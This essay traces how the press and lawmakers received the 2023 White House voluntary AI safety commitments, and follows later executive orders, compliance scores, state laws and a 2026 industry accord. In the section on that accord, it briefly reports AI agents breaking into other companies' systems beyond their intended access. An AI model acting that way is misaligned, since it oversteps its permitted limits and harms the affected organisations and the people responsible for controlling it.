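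The following week, Axios reported, without quoting any Republicans, that lawmakers had welcomed Biden's attention to AI but were sceptical of the voluntary commitments. Ed Markey of Massachusetts wanted legislation "before it's too late". Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut tweeted that the White House guidelines were "a sound start, but unspecific & voluntary". Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was glad the administration had secured the commitments but said Congress needed to act. Angus King of Maine praised the watermarking plan but asked for more.

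The senators also had their own reasons to distrust voluntary promises. Axios reported that during about eight years of attempts to regulate social media, lawmakers would propose a bill, companies would announce a new promise, and the bill would die. This had happened to Klobuchar's Honest Ads Act, which dealt with online political advertising. If the pattern held for AI, the commitments could do harm by delaying a law. That was a more serious criticism than the usual one, that they lacked penalties. Axios also pointed out that the senators' scepticism would mean little if Congress did nothing.

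### A request that the White House partly met

Warner wrote to Biden on Monday 24 July that the commitments applied largely to the companies' most advanced products, a limit most newspapers had missed (*Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation*, 2023). He asked the administration to extend all the commitments to less capable models, which criminals could also misuse. He also wanted promises aimed at consumers, including protection against sexual images made without consent, and a better way for companies to report security threats. Leading AI companies had told his committee that they would not know how best to report a suspected break-in.

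Warner's staff probably learned of the scope clause by reading the commitments document, which was public. They could also have seen it in AP's coverage, which had mentioned the clause since Friday afternoon.

Seven weeks later, the September version extended the promises to many models below the industry's frontier. This was the clearest case of policy moving towards what a critic had asked for, though the new text still left out the small models that worried Warner. The White House may just have been adapting the terms to the eight new companies. If outside criticism prompted the change, it probably didn't come from the press, since few reporters had mentioned the original limit on which models were covered.

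Warner followed up in August with letters to the chief executives of 13 companies, including all seven that had made the commitments, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Intelligence Chair Probes AI Companies* (2023). The letter to Anthropic repeats sentences from his July letter to Biden almost word for word, including the complaint about less capable models. Nextgov's *Lawmaker pushes AI companies for more safety and security commitments* (2023) quoted his view that responsibility "ultimately lies with Congress".

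The commitments also gave senators something to question companies about. On 12 September, the day the White House named Nvidia among the new companies making the commitments, Klobuchar raised the pledge with Nvidia's chief scientist at a Senate hearing. She asked what the company had done to ensure responsible use of AI, according to Tiber Creek Group (2023), a Washington consultancy.

### Blumenthal's hearing on 25 July

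Senator Blumenthal chaired a Senate hearing on AI regulation four days after the July announcement. He called the White House meeting "historic" and the commitments "profoundly significant", warmer language than any of the main news reports had used. He then told the witnesses that the commitments were "unspecific and unenforceable", as "we all know, and you have pointed out in your testimony". The transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is the best available evidence of where the influential senator got this criticism.

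His wording resembles the New York Times's complaint that one promise had "no specificity", but he credited the witnesses, not a newspaper, and had already used "unspecific" in his earlier tweet. He also objected that, on some of the most serious issues, companies had promised only to "give attention to the problem". The commitments document similarly lists dangers that need "significant attention", so he or his staff had probably read it.

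The witnesses all wanted binding rules, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that had made the commitments. Amodei said that private action was not enough and that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. He correctly described the watermarking promise as mainly about sound and images, and said a legal duty to label AI content would help. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal called for licences and independent audits. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted the government to "go beyond the voluntary steps announced last Friday" and force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules.

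Senators also cited the press at this hearing, but on other subjects. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, cited press reports about Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI. He also entered into the record a Wall Street Journal article about the people who clean up ChatGPT's output. His opening statement doesn't mention the commitments. Hawley's questions show that senators were willing to name a news report when it helped them. Blumenthal's choice to credit the witnesses is more informative for that reason.

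Blumenthal also used the commitments to argue for regulation. He said they showed that security testing and transparency were "achievable" and would not stifle innovation. Even weak promises could help the case for a law, because companies would find it harder to call a requirement impossible after voluntarily agreeing to the same thing.

In this case, the press picked up a criticism made in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Senators call for AI regulation as concerns for national security grow* quoted Blumenthal's phrase "unspecific and unenforceable". His own press release, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quoted "It's only a start" in its summary and included the harsher phrase only in the transcript below.

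### The Senate forums

Schumer held his closed meetings on AI after the commitments but had planned them before. WilmerHale's *Congress and the White House Announce Framework Working Group and Plans* (2023), dated 28 June, described his proposal to bring experts together and advise Congress on regulation. The July coverage therefore could not have caused the meetings, though it may have given participants something to discuss.

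Experts also spoke directly to senators at a December forum on extreme risks. Russell told the forum, in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), that his remarks drew partly on his July testimony. Senators who heard him could learn without press coverage that scientists wanted more than voluntary promises.

The forums produced a 20-page "roadmap" rather than a law. Schumer's bipartisan group published it in May 2024, after nine forums and meetings with more than 170 people. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI but proposed no specific regulation, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Senate AI group punts on regulation while urging the government to spend*. The group left the drafting of legislation to Senate committees. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the forums "a stalling tactic". Suresh Venkatasubramanian,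 who had defended the voluntary commitments in July 2023, said he felt "betrayed".

Members of Congress and the press often described the commitments as weak. Leading senators had agreed for ten months that voluntary promises were insufficient, but Congress had not passed a general AI law. Schumer said this was because AI was changing too quickly to regulate easily.

### What Executive Order 14110 made compulsory

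*Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, turned parts of three commitments into duties to report to the government. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to demand information from developers of the most powerful models.

The table compares the July commitments with the order's rules for AI developers and its section on AI-generated content.

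| July commitment | Counterpart in the order |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Developers report test results and what they did about them |
| Information sharing | Developers report planned and current training to the government, but have no duty to tell rivals |
| Protecting model weights | Developers report who holds the weights and how they protect them |
| Rewards for finding flaws | No reporting duty |
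| Watermarking | The Commerce Department reports on available methods |
| Public reports | Developers report to the government, not the public |
| Research on societal risks | No reporting duty |
| AI for society's problems | No reporting duty |

These duties concerned disclosure more than conduct. If a company's tests found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to report the result and any steps it had taken to reduce the danger, but the reporting rules didn't forbid it to release the model. They also didn't require the company to hire outside testers, which the voluntary commitment encouraged. The duties applied whether or not a company had joined the White House deal.

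The order also replaced the vague scope clause with numerical thresholds. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report computing clusters that could perform about 10²⁰ operations a second or more. Running at 10²⁰ operations a second without interruption, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

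The timing strongly suggests that news coverage did not cause the order. An official told reporters on 20 July that it was coming, and the fact sheet repeated this the next day. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, opened its report with the planned order and mentioned the companies second. But the administration then had more than three months to write or revise the text, so coverage could still have affected the details.

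The order defines watermarking as something that can apply to "photos, videos, audio clips, or text". The July commitment covered only sound and images, though Reuters and others wrongly reported that it also covered text. The officials who drafted the order need not have copied that mistake, because they were defining the technique in general and researchers can watermark text.

The order's wording on red-teaming supports the White House's later statement that the order "built on" the commitments. Until official testing guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, a model's use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. All four subjects have close counterparts in the commitments document, though the order's list leaves out bias, which the companies had also agreed to test for.

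The order partly answered the critics who had called the commitments unenforceable. But the White House had written in July that the commitments were a first step towards binding obligations, so officials could have reached the same position without reading any criticism. Officials and the press could also both see that the July text contained no penalty.

By October 2024, developers had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to a White House summary of the order's first year. The department had proposed a rule in September to make such reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

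### Two more voluntary deals

Companies and governments continued to announce voluntary agreements while the order was in force. On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies agreed at the Munich Security Conference to take "reasonable precautions" against AI fakes that could deceive voters. In AP's report, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) called the accord "largely symbolic" in their own words. They wrote that the companies had not promised to ban or remove the fakes, and that the vague terms had probably helped to attract so many companies.

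O'Brien had also co-written AP's story about the July 2023 commitments. That story raised doubts near the top about accountability but did not call the deal symbolic. AP's headline did not contain the word "voluntary", which appeared in the new headline on the PBS site. The later accord may have been weaker, so the change in tone doesn't prove that AP had lost patience with such deals. A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, judged in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that the promises were no substitute for enforceable rules.

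In May 2024, before a summit in Seoul, companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI made another set of commitments. They agreed to publish plans defining when a model's risks were too great and explaining how they would reduce them. Maruccia's article for the trade site TechSpot, *AI companies sign new voluntary commitments pledging AI safety*, appeared under the word "Facepalm". He wrote that the agreement had "no enforceable measures" and questioned whether the companies deserved to be trusted at all.

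Both headlines used "voluntary", compared with five of the 27 from July 2023. Two stories are too few to establish a trend, and TechSpot is a small, often sarcastic outlet, but they show that at least some journalists now say early in a story that the commitments aren't binding. Governments and companies kept making voluntary deals, which is some evidence that sceptical coverage did not discourage them.

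### Apple joins, and the White House changes its tone

Apple accepted the commitments in July 2024, a year after the first seven companies, bringing the total to 16. The White House, which had called the commitments "only a first step" a year earlier, said Apple's signing was "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Officials announced it in the second paragraph of a statement mostly about work done under the executive order, presenting the voluntary commitments and the compulsory reports as parts of one success.

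The announcement does not specify whether Apple accepted the July or the September scope clause. The difference mattered because Apple had released few large AI models, so the July version might have required little of it.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, defended the results at a Washington event that September. He said that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish reports on major new systems, including test results. The administration secured more voluntary commitments that month, when several AI developers agreed to take steps against AI-generated sexual images. Describing the commitments as an agreement helped officials promote them and repeat the method, whether or not newspapers described them that way.

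### What had changed after a year

A year after the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the companies what they had done. Heikkila (2024), in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, reviewed each commitment using the companies' answers and comments from outside experts. The review found better red-teaming and more watermarking, but no meaningful progress on transparency or accountability. Merve Hickok, the only outside critic the New York Times had quoted about the second round, saw "some good practices towards their own products" but said the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and protecting people's rights. The latter comment also appears in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Hickok*.

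The review's mixed verdict fits the text of the commitments. Testing and watermarking are technical work a company can do alone, but accountability requires someone outside the company with the power to object, and the commitments gave no one that power. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement the commitments caused. Several companies were already red-teaming their models in July 2023, and competition and the executive order gave them other reasons to continue.

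Heikkila recalled that the commitments had been "hailed" at the time. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another one-year review, described them as having been "seen at the time as a landmark event". These descriptions don't fit the mild headlines and frequent doubts of the July 2023 coverage, but they are closer to how politicians reacted. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and Blumenthal used the word "historic". The retrospectives therefore make the early reception seem warmer than it was and the later disappointment seem like more of a reversal.

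A fuller set of company answers appeared in November in Amy Miller's (2024) *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, written for the legal news service MLex. Six of the first seven companies described their progress in detail, while Inflection sent only a general statement. All said that they tested new systems internally and externally before release. Anthropic and OpenAI also worked with government testers in Britain and the United States, and Google said that its watermarking tool covered text as well as images, audio and video. Watermarking text went beyond the July promise, although several reporters had wrongly said that the companies would do it.

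Miller noticed that none of the companies' updates used the word "audit". AP had pointed to a similar gap on the first day, when it asked who would audit the technology. The companies were also describing their own work, so their answers are better evidence of what they wanted to be known for than of how good the work was.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had criticized the commitments in July 2023, had by then filed a complaint about OpenAI with the FTC. It accused the company of failing to test and manage risks properly and of no longer publishing details of its training data. The complaint brought the use of consumer law against AI companies closer to a practical test, although companies had not promised to disclose training data in the July commitments.

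Senate witnesses were still arguing against self-regulation in September 2024. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told another Blumenthal hearing that the White House commitments were "positive steps. But not enough" (Harris, 2024). In 2018, he said, Facebook's owner cut the number of viral videos on its platforms, TikTok attracted their viewers, and the company later brought such videos back to compete. A voluntary AI safeguard could fail the same way if it was expensive and a rival did without it. Harris drew on his experience inside a company, so his testimony is another example of criticism that reached senators directly rather than through a newspaper.

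### What a news frame can change

Even if coverage didn't direct policy, it could have changed what the public wanted from government. A survey experiment from May 2024 gives some idea of how large that effect might be. The researchers randomly divided about 3,000 American adults into three groups. One group read only a short definition of AI, while the other two also read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

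The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from that of the group who read only the definition.

| Question | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have good effects on jobs, health, safety, education and daily life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
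| How important is federal regulation? | No reduction | +0.21 |

The last row is the most relevant to the commitments. Reading about AI's risks made people slightly more supportive of regulation, but reading about its benefits did not make them less supportive. If news about the July deal had the same effect, positive headlines would have done little to reduce public demand for a law. That is very uncertain, because the mock articles were about AI in general, not about whether a voluntary agreement was good enough.

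The conditions also favoured framing effects more than ordinary reading does. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article or failed an attention check, and each person saw only one side. A reader of the New York Times on 21 July would have seen all three frames in one story, while someone glancing at AP's headline would have read about a dozen words. An earlier American experiment used one-sentence messages with images and found much smaller differences. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent with no message, 59 per cent after a positive one and 55 per cent after a negative one.

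Members of Congress are harder to persuade than survey respondents, or at least have more information. Warner had a committee staff, Blumenthal had heard sworn testimony from Amodei and Russell, and Klobuchar had watched social media companies make promises while her bill stalled. A shift of 0.21 points among voters on a seven-point scale would have affected them only indirectly, and most senators who spoke publicly about the commitments already wanted a law.

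## Compliance scores, new laws and a new voluntary accord, 2025–2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the compulsory reports that had given parts of the 2023 commitments some legal force. AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists the order as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). Wang and colleagues pointed out that Trump left the commitments in place. The companies had intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Revoking the order made such regulations less likely at the federal level, so the commitments still applied under their own wording.

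Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, made the first full attempt to check whether companies were keeping their promises. They posted their study in August 2025 and revised it that September.

### Scoring 16 companies

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. The three indicators for red-teaming were whether a company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests covered every danger on the White House's list. The seventh commitment, on societal risks, had four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. To get that point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

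Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on each of 30 indicators, citing a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6 per cent), and the whole group settled the other 117. The researchers used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and bug bounty pages. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

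The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple, the last to join, scored 13.3. The companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, although one of them, Inflection, scored 36.7. Those that joined in September averaged 44.6.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with no points |
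|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| AI for society's problems | 3 | 35% | 5 |

The third row has two figures because the study gives the average for protecting model weights as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the introduction but gets all three points in the detailed table. Protecting weights has the lowest average either way. The overall average of 53.3 per cent includes Palantir's three points, and would be 52.7 per cent without them.

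### Why a zero may not be a breach

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may have broken its promise, or kept it and published nothing about it.

The scores on model weights are especially hard to interpret for this reason. A company that stored its weights in a locked-down system but never mentioned it would score the same as one that left them on a shared drive. It might have good reason not to mention it, since a detailed account of its defences could help an attacker. But some disclosure was evidently possible, since OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with controls on access, and Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats.

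Red-teaming is a clearer example of the gap between companies' practices and the public evidence for them. Amazon and Microsoft both told MLex in November 2024 that they tested new systems externally before release, yet neither received the point for external red-teaming. Either their public documents gave too little detail about the testing, or the companies told MLex more than they could substantiate.

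The sixth commitment was a promise to publish reports, so silence is harder to excuse under it. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. A zero here is much closer to a breach, but it isn't proof of one, because the researchers scored every company's flagship model and some flagships may have fallen outside the scope clause the company had accepted. Inflection, for example, had promised reports only on models more powerful than the industry's July 2023 frontier.

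Some scores are also too generous. Eight of the companies received full marks for watermarking even though they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Leaving out those 32 automatic points would lower the overall average from 53.3 to 50 per cent. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to a forum, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it a point for protecting children, even though the researchers thought the encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of abuse.

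### The July criticisms, tested

The results strongly support the complaint that the commitments were vague. Two people who had studied the text closely disagreed about nearly a quarter of the scores, and Wang and colleagues named ambiguous wording as a core reason, along with the uneven detail in companies' documents. They had the most difficulty with the seventh commitment, which Kevin Roose had called extremely fuzzy in July 2023. They doubted that such general promises were meaningful at all.

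They also agreed with the critics who had asked how anyone would hold the companies to account, writing that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress. For future deals, they suggested that each company publish a report after six months listing what it had done for each commitment. Anthropic already kept a web page of this kind.

The evidence is weaker on the complaint that the companies had merely promised what they already did, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and cannot show what changed. But its scores do count against the complaint's strongest example, rewards for finding flaws, which had looked like existing practice because OpenAI and others already ran bounty programmes. Eighteen months later, half of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence of compliance,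 but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The complaint was accurate for OpenAI and a few of its rivals, but many of the companies that joined later were not already doing what they promised.

Roose had thought the promise on model weights was straightforward. Companies may well have kept it, but it proved the hardest promise for outsiders to confirm.

Some of the low scores reflect the choice of companies more than their conduct, since several had few models of their own to protect. The researchers recommended tailoring future commitments to particular companies or parts of the industry. The complaint about training data remained untested because the companies had made no promises about that data.

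Journalists also used the commitments to judge companies. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn had identified public shaming as almost the only sanction available, and in April 2025 his magazine applied it to Google. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a report, in "apparent violation" of its promises to the US government and at international summits. The violation remained only apparent because nobody was responsible for ruling on it. The episode came after the study's cut-off date and did not affect Google's score of 86 per cent for public reports.

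Few reporters predicted this use of the commitments in their July 2023 stories. They could compare a company's behaviour with a specific public promise, even after the administration that had obtained the promise left office.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

States passed binding AI rules when Congress had not. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first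 state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The 2023 commitments contained no fines, no auditor and no deadline for reporting an accident. They asked for public reports describing individual models and the tests on them, but not for safety frameworks, which explain in advance how a company will deal with dangerous models in general. If a company's model broke into another firm's computers, the 2023 text would have required the company to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities. In New York, the company would have three days to report the break-in if it counted as a critical safety incident.

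New York's revenue threshold is also far easier to apply than the scope clause, because accountants can check whether a company earned $500 million. The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer the New York law covers. A first fine may therefore matter mainly because it is public.

It is unclear whether these laws end the voluntary commitments. The 2023 text does not specify whether state rules count as regulations on the same issues. Safety frameworks and incident reports overlap with the promises on public reports and information sharing, but much less with those on bounties for outsiders or research on climate change.

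The three tests used for federal policy (timing, wording and shared sources) give little reason to think that coverage of the 2023 deal influenced the laws. AP asked on the first day who would audit the companies, and Illinois law now provides for auditors. But Yoshua Bengio asked for independent audits at a Senate hearing four days after the announcement, so legislators could have taken the idea from experts. The safety frameworks also resemble the plans that companies agreed to publish under the Seoul commitments of May 2024 more closely than anything in the White House text. The first of the laws took effect almost two and a half years after the July 2023 stories, by which time there were many other reasons to act.

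Voluntary agreements may have influenced the laws more than press coverage of the agreements did. A company that has already agreed to publish a framework has weaker grounds for calling one impractical. Senator Blumenthal made that argument about the 2023 commitments within days of their announcement.

### The White House returns to AI safety

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to draw up a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The marketing news site PPC Land presented this as a revival of the safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. The comparison is loose, because Biden's order had required developers to report their test results, while the new framework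 concerned access to the models themselves.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. All but SpaceX had accepted the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which were in the first group to accept those commitments, were not among the six.

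The one-page accord has four parts. The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" on their AI, monitor its safety internally, hire an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's findings. They also agreed to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a response to recent incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems.

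| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, later 16 | Six |
| Undertakings | Eight | Four |
| Outside check | Independent experts help with red-teaming | An external auditor |
| Who receives the results | The public, with exceptions | A committee of the company's board |
| Future law | "only a first step" towards binding obligations | "it may make sense to codify these steps" |
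| Deadlines | None | Announced nine weeks later |
| Stated penalty | None | None |

The auditor is the accord's main advance on the 2023 commitments, but the accord is weaker on public reporting. Under the sixth commitment of 2023, companies were to publish a report on each major new model, while the auditors' findings under the accord go to the board. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be publicly verifiable. The new text is also vaguer about legislation, because the phrase "may make sense" doesn't commit anyone to it.

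### Headlines about the accord

Of ten headlines about the signing, sorted by the rule used for July 2023, seven use the agreement frame, one uses the weakness frame, and two are hard to classify. None uses the first-step frame. The agreement frame was similarly common in July 2023, when 23 of 27 headlines used it.

The agreement headlines come from a mixture of large and small outlets:

- The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), over a Reuters story
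- CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*
- TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*
- Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, for Infosecurity Magazine
- Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which continues "Tech Chiefs Sign Trump's AI Accord"
- Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* Accord
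- Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, for the same Indian newspaper

Only The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) clearly used the weakness frame, and it appeared four days after the signing.

The two doubtful headlines both quote Trump. AP's was *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump had used the term as praise, telling reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing", but many readers would take it as a warning. Axios's was *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump had compared the accord to a constitution, and the quotation marks may express doubt about the comparison or just show that the word was his.

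The wording changed more than the frames did. Five of the ten headlines contain "voluntary", compared with five of the 27 from July 2023, and AP's "self-police" conveys the same idea. Someone who saw only the headlines was therefore much more likely in 2026 to learn that the companies were supervising themselves. Ten headlines are too few to show a change across the whole press, and Trump may have encouraged the change by calling the agreement "morally binding", which draws attention to the fact that it is not legally binding.

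### What the first stories asked

The full stories by AP, Reuters and Axios do not mention the 2023 commitments by name. AP came closest, with Rugaber and colleagues writing that some of the accord's measures were things the companies were "already taking in some form or have previously committed to doing". The Wall Street Journal had made nearly the same complaint in July 2023, but AP did not report that five of the six companies had made earlier promises at the White House, or how well they had kept them. The scores by Wang and colleagues had been public for a year and would have given the story some numbers.

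Background on the 2023 commitments was the most useful thing missing from the coverage. With it, readers could have asked why the new text dropped the public reports, or what had happened to the earlier promise to use outside testers.

The first stories varied in how they covered enforcement. Basu called the accord "deliberately light-touch" and wrote that it formalized industry self-regulation. AP quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who wanted legal liability and regulation. But AP did not state outright that the accord had no penalty. The Reuters story in The Straits Times did not mention penalties and quoted no critic of the text. The News International later made the plainest statement, writing in its first sentence that the accord "carries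 no stated consequences" for a company that ignores it. Kanchwala's summary also stated that the accord created no legally binding rules.

AP's July 2023 story had an approving headline but raised doubts about accountability in its second paragraph. Its 2026 story had a more pointed headline, but the first criticism of the accord's substance came in the twelfth paragraph, after a long account of the signing and Trump's remarks.

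Reuters reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. It also cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Both facts help explain why a president and an industry might want to be seen agreeing on safety, though neither concerns the accord's text. In July 2023, only the Daily Caller News Foundation's story looked at donations in this way.

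The supporters quoted also disagreed about what had happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu, and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's remarks match the first-step frame and Sacks's matches the agreement frame. Supporters of the 2023 commitments had split in the same way.

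### Accuracy, and the December deadlines

The 2026 stories contain fewer plain errors than those of July 2023, probably in part because the accord's text was short. Trump posted the whole page on social media, so reporters did not have to rely on a fact sheet broader than the document it summarized.

AP and Reuters still differed on what the auditors would assess. AP wrote that an auditor would assess whether the companies' controls were working, and Reuters wrote that auditors would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended. An audit of controls might check that staff review a model's activity logs every week, and a company could pass it even if the model itself would fail a test of whether it worked as intended.

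Some outlets also made the accord sound closer to law than it was. Open Magazine reported that the White House was weighing whether to turn it into binding regulation. The accord's sentence about codifying the steps "over time" is much more tentative, and Free Press Journal summarized it more fairly as "scope for future federal legislation". Basu called the reference to law "vague".

The administration gave the job of following up to a task force, which formally adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported for Semafor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed them for The Next Web:

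| What each company is to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Aim to have a board committee meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

The accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments. On 1 January 2027, a reporter can ask six companies to name their auditors. But hiring an auditor is the easier step, and Stan noted that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The last item is weaker still, since a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting can miss the date without breaking its word. The 2023 text used "work toward" in the same way.

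The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) both wrongly suggest that the government imposed the deadlines. According to the Semafor report that Political Wire quoted beneath its headline, officials and company leaders agreed on the dates together, and the accord is "nonbinding". AP's phrase "safeguards set by the White House" had similarly made a voluntary deal sound like an order in July 2023.

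### Did the press shape the accord?

The accord's timing suggests that it was a response to events in 2026. AI agents had recently broken into outside systems, and midterm elections were five weeks away. AP described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology. News reports about the break-ins presumably contributed to those fears, so the press may have helped create demand for a deal. But this does not show that coverage of the 2023 commitments affected the new accord's terms.

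The wording also doesn't suggest that officials or executives borrowed from press coverage. None of those quoted by AP, Reuters and Axios mentioned the earlier commitments or credited a news report. If anything, the press borrowed from politicians, as it had with Blumenthal's "unspecific and unenforceable". Trump used the terms "self-police", "constitution" and "morally binding", and editors put all three in headlines.

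Only the outside auditor resembles a press criticism from 2023, and state and federal legislation is a much closer source for it. The News International pointed out that internal controls and outside auditors had appeared in state and federal drafts. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, two months before the signing. A developer that will need an annual audit in Illinois from 2028 gives up little by promising the White House that it will hire an auditor now.

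The June executive order is a more plausible case of press influence. On 22 May 2026, Politico published a leaked draft that proposed a 90-day review period. Trump had been due to sign that version in late May but delayed after objections from the industry, including from Sacks, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land. The order he signed in June allowed 30 days. Publishing the draft may have helped opponents to organize, although people with Sacks's connections could have learned its contents without the press. If the leak did matter, it was because it made the text public while officials could still change it. Reporters had no such opportunity in July 2023, because the companies had agreed to the commitments before the first story appeared.
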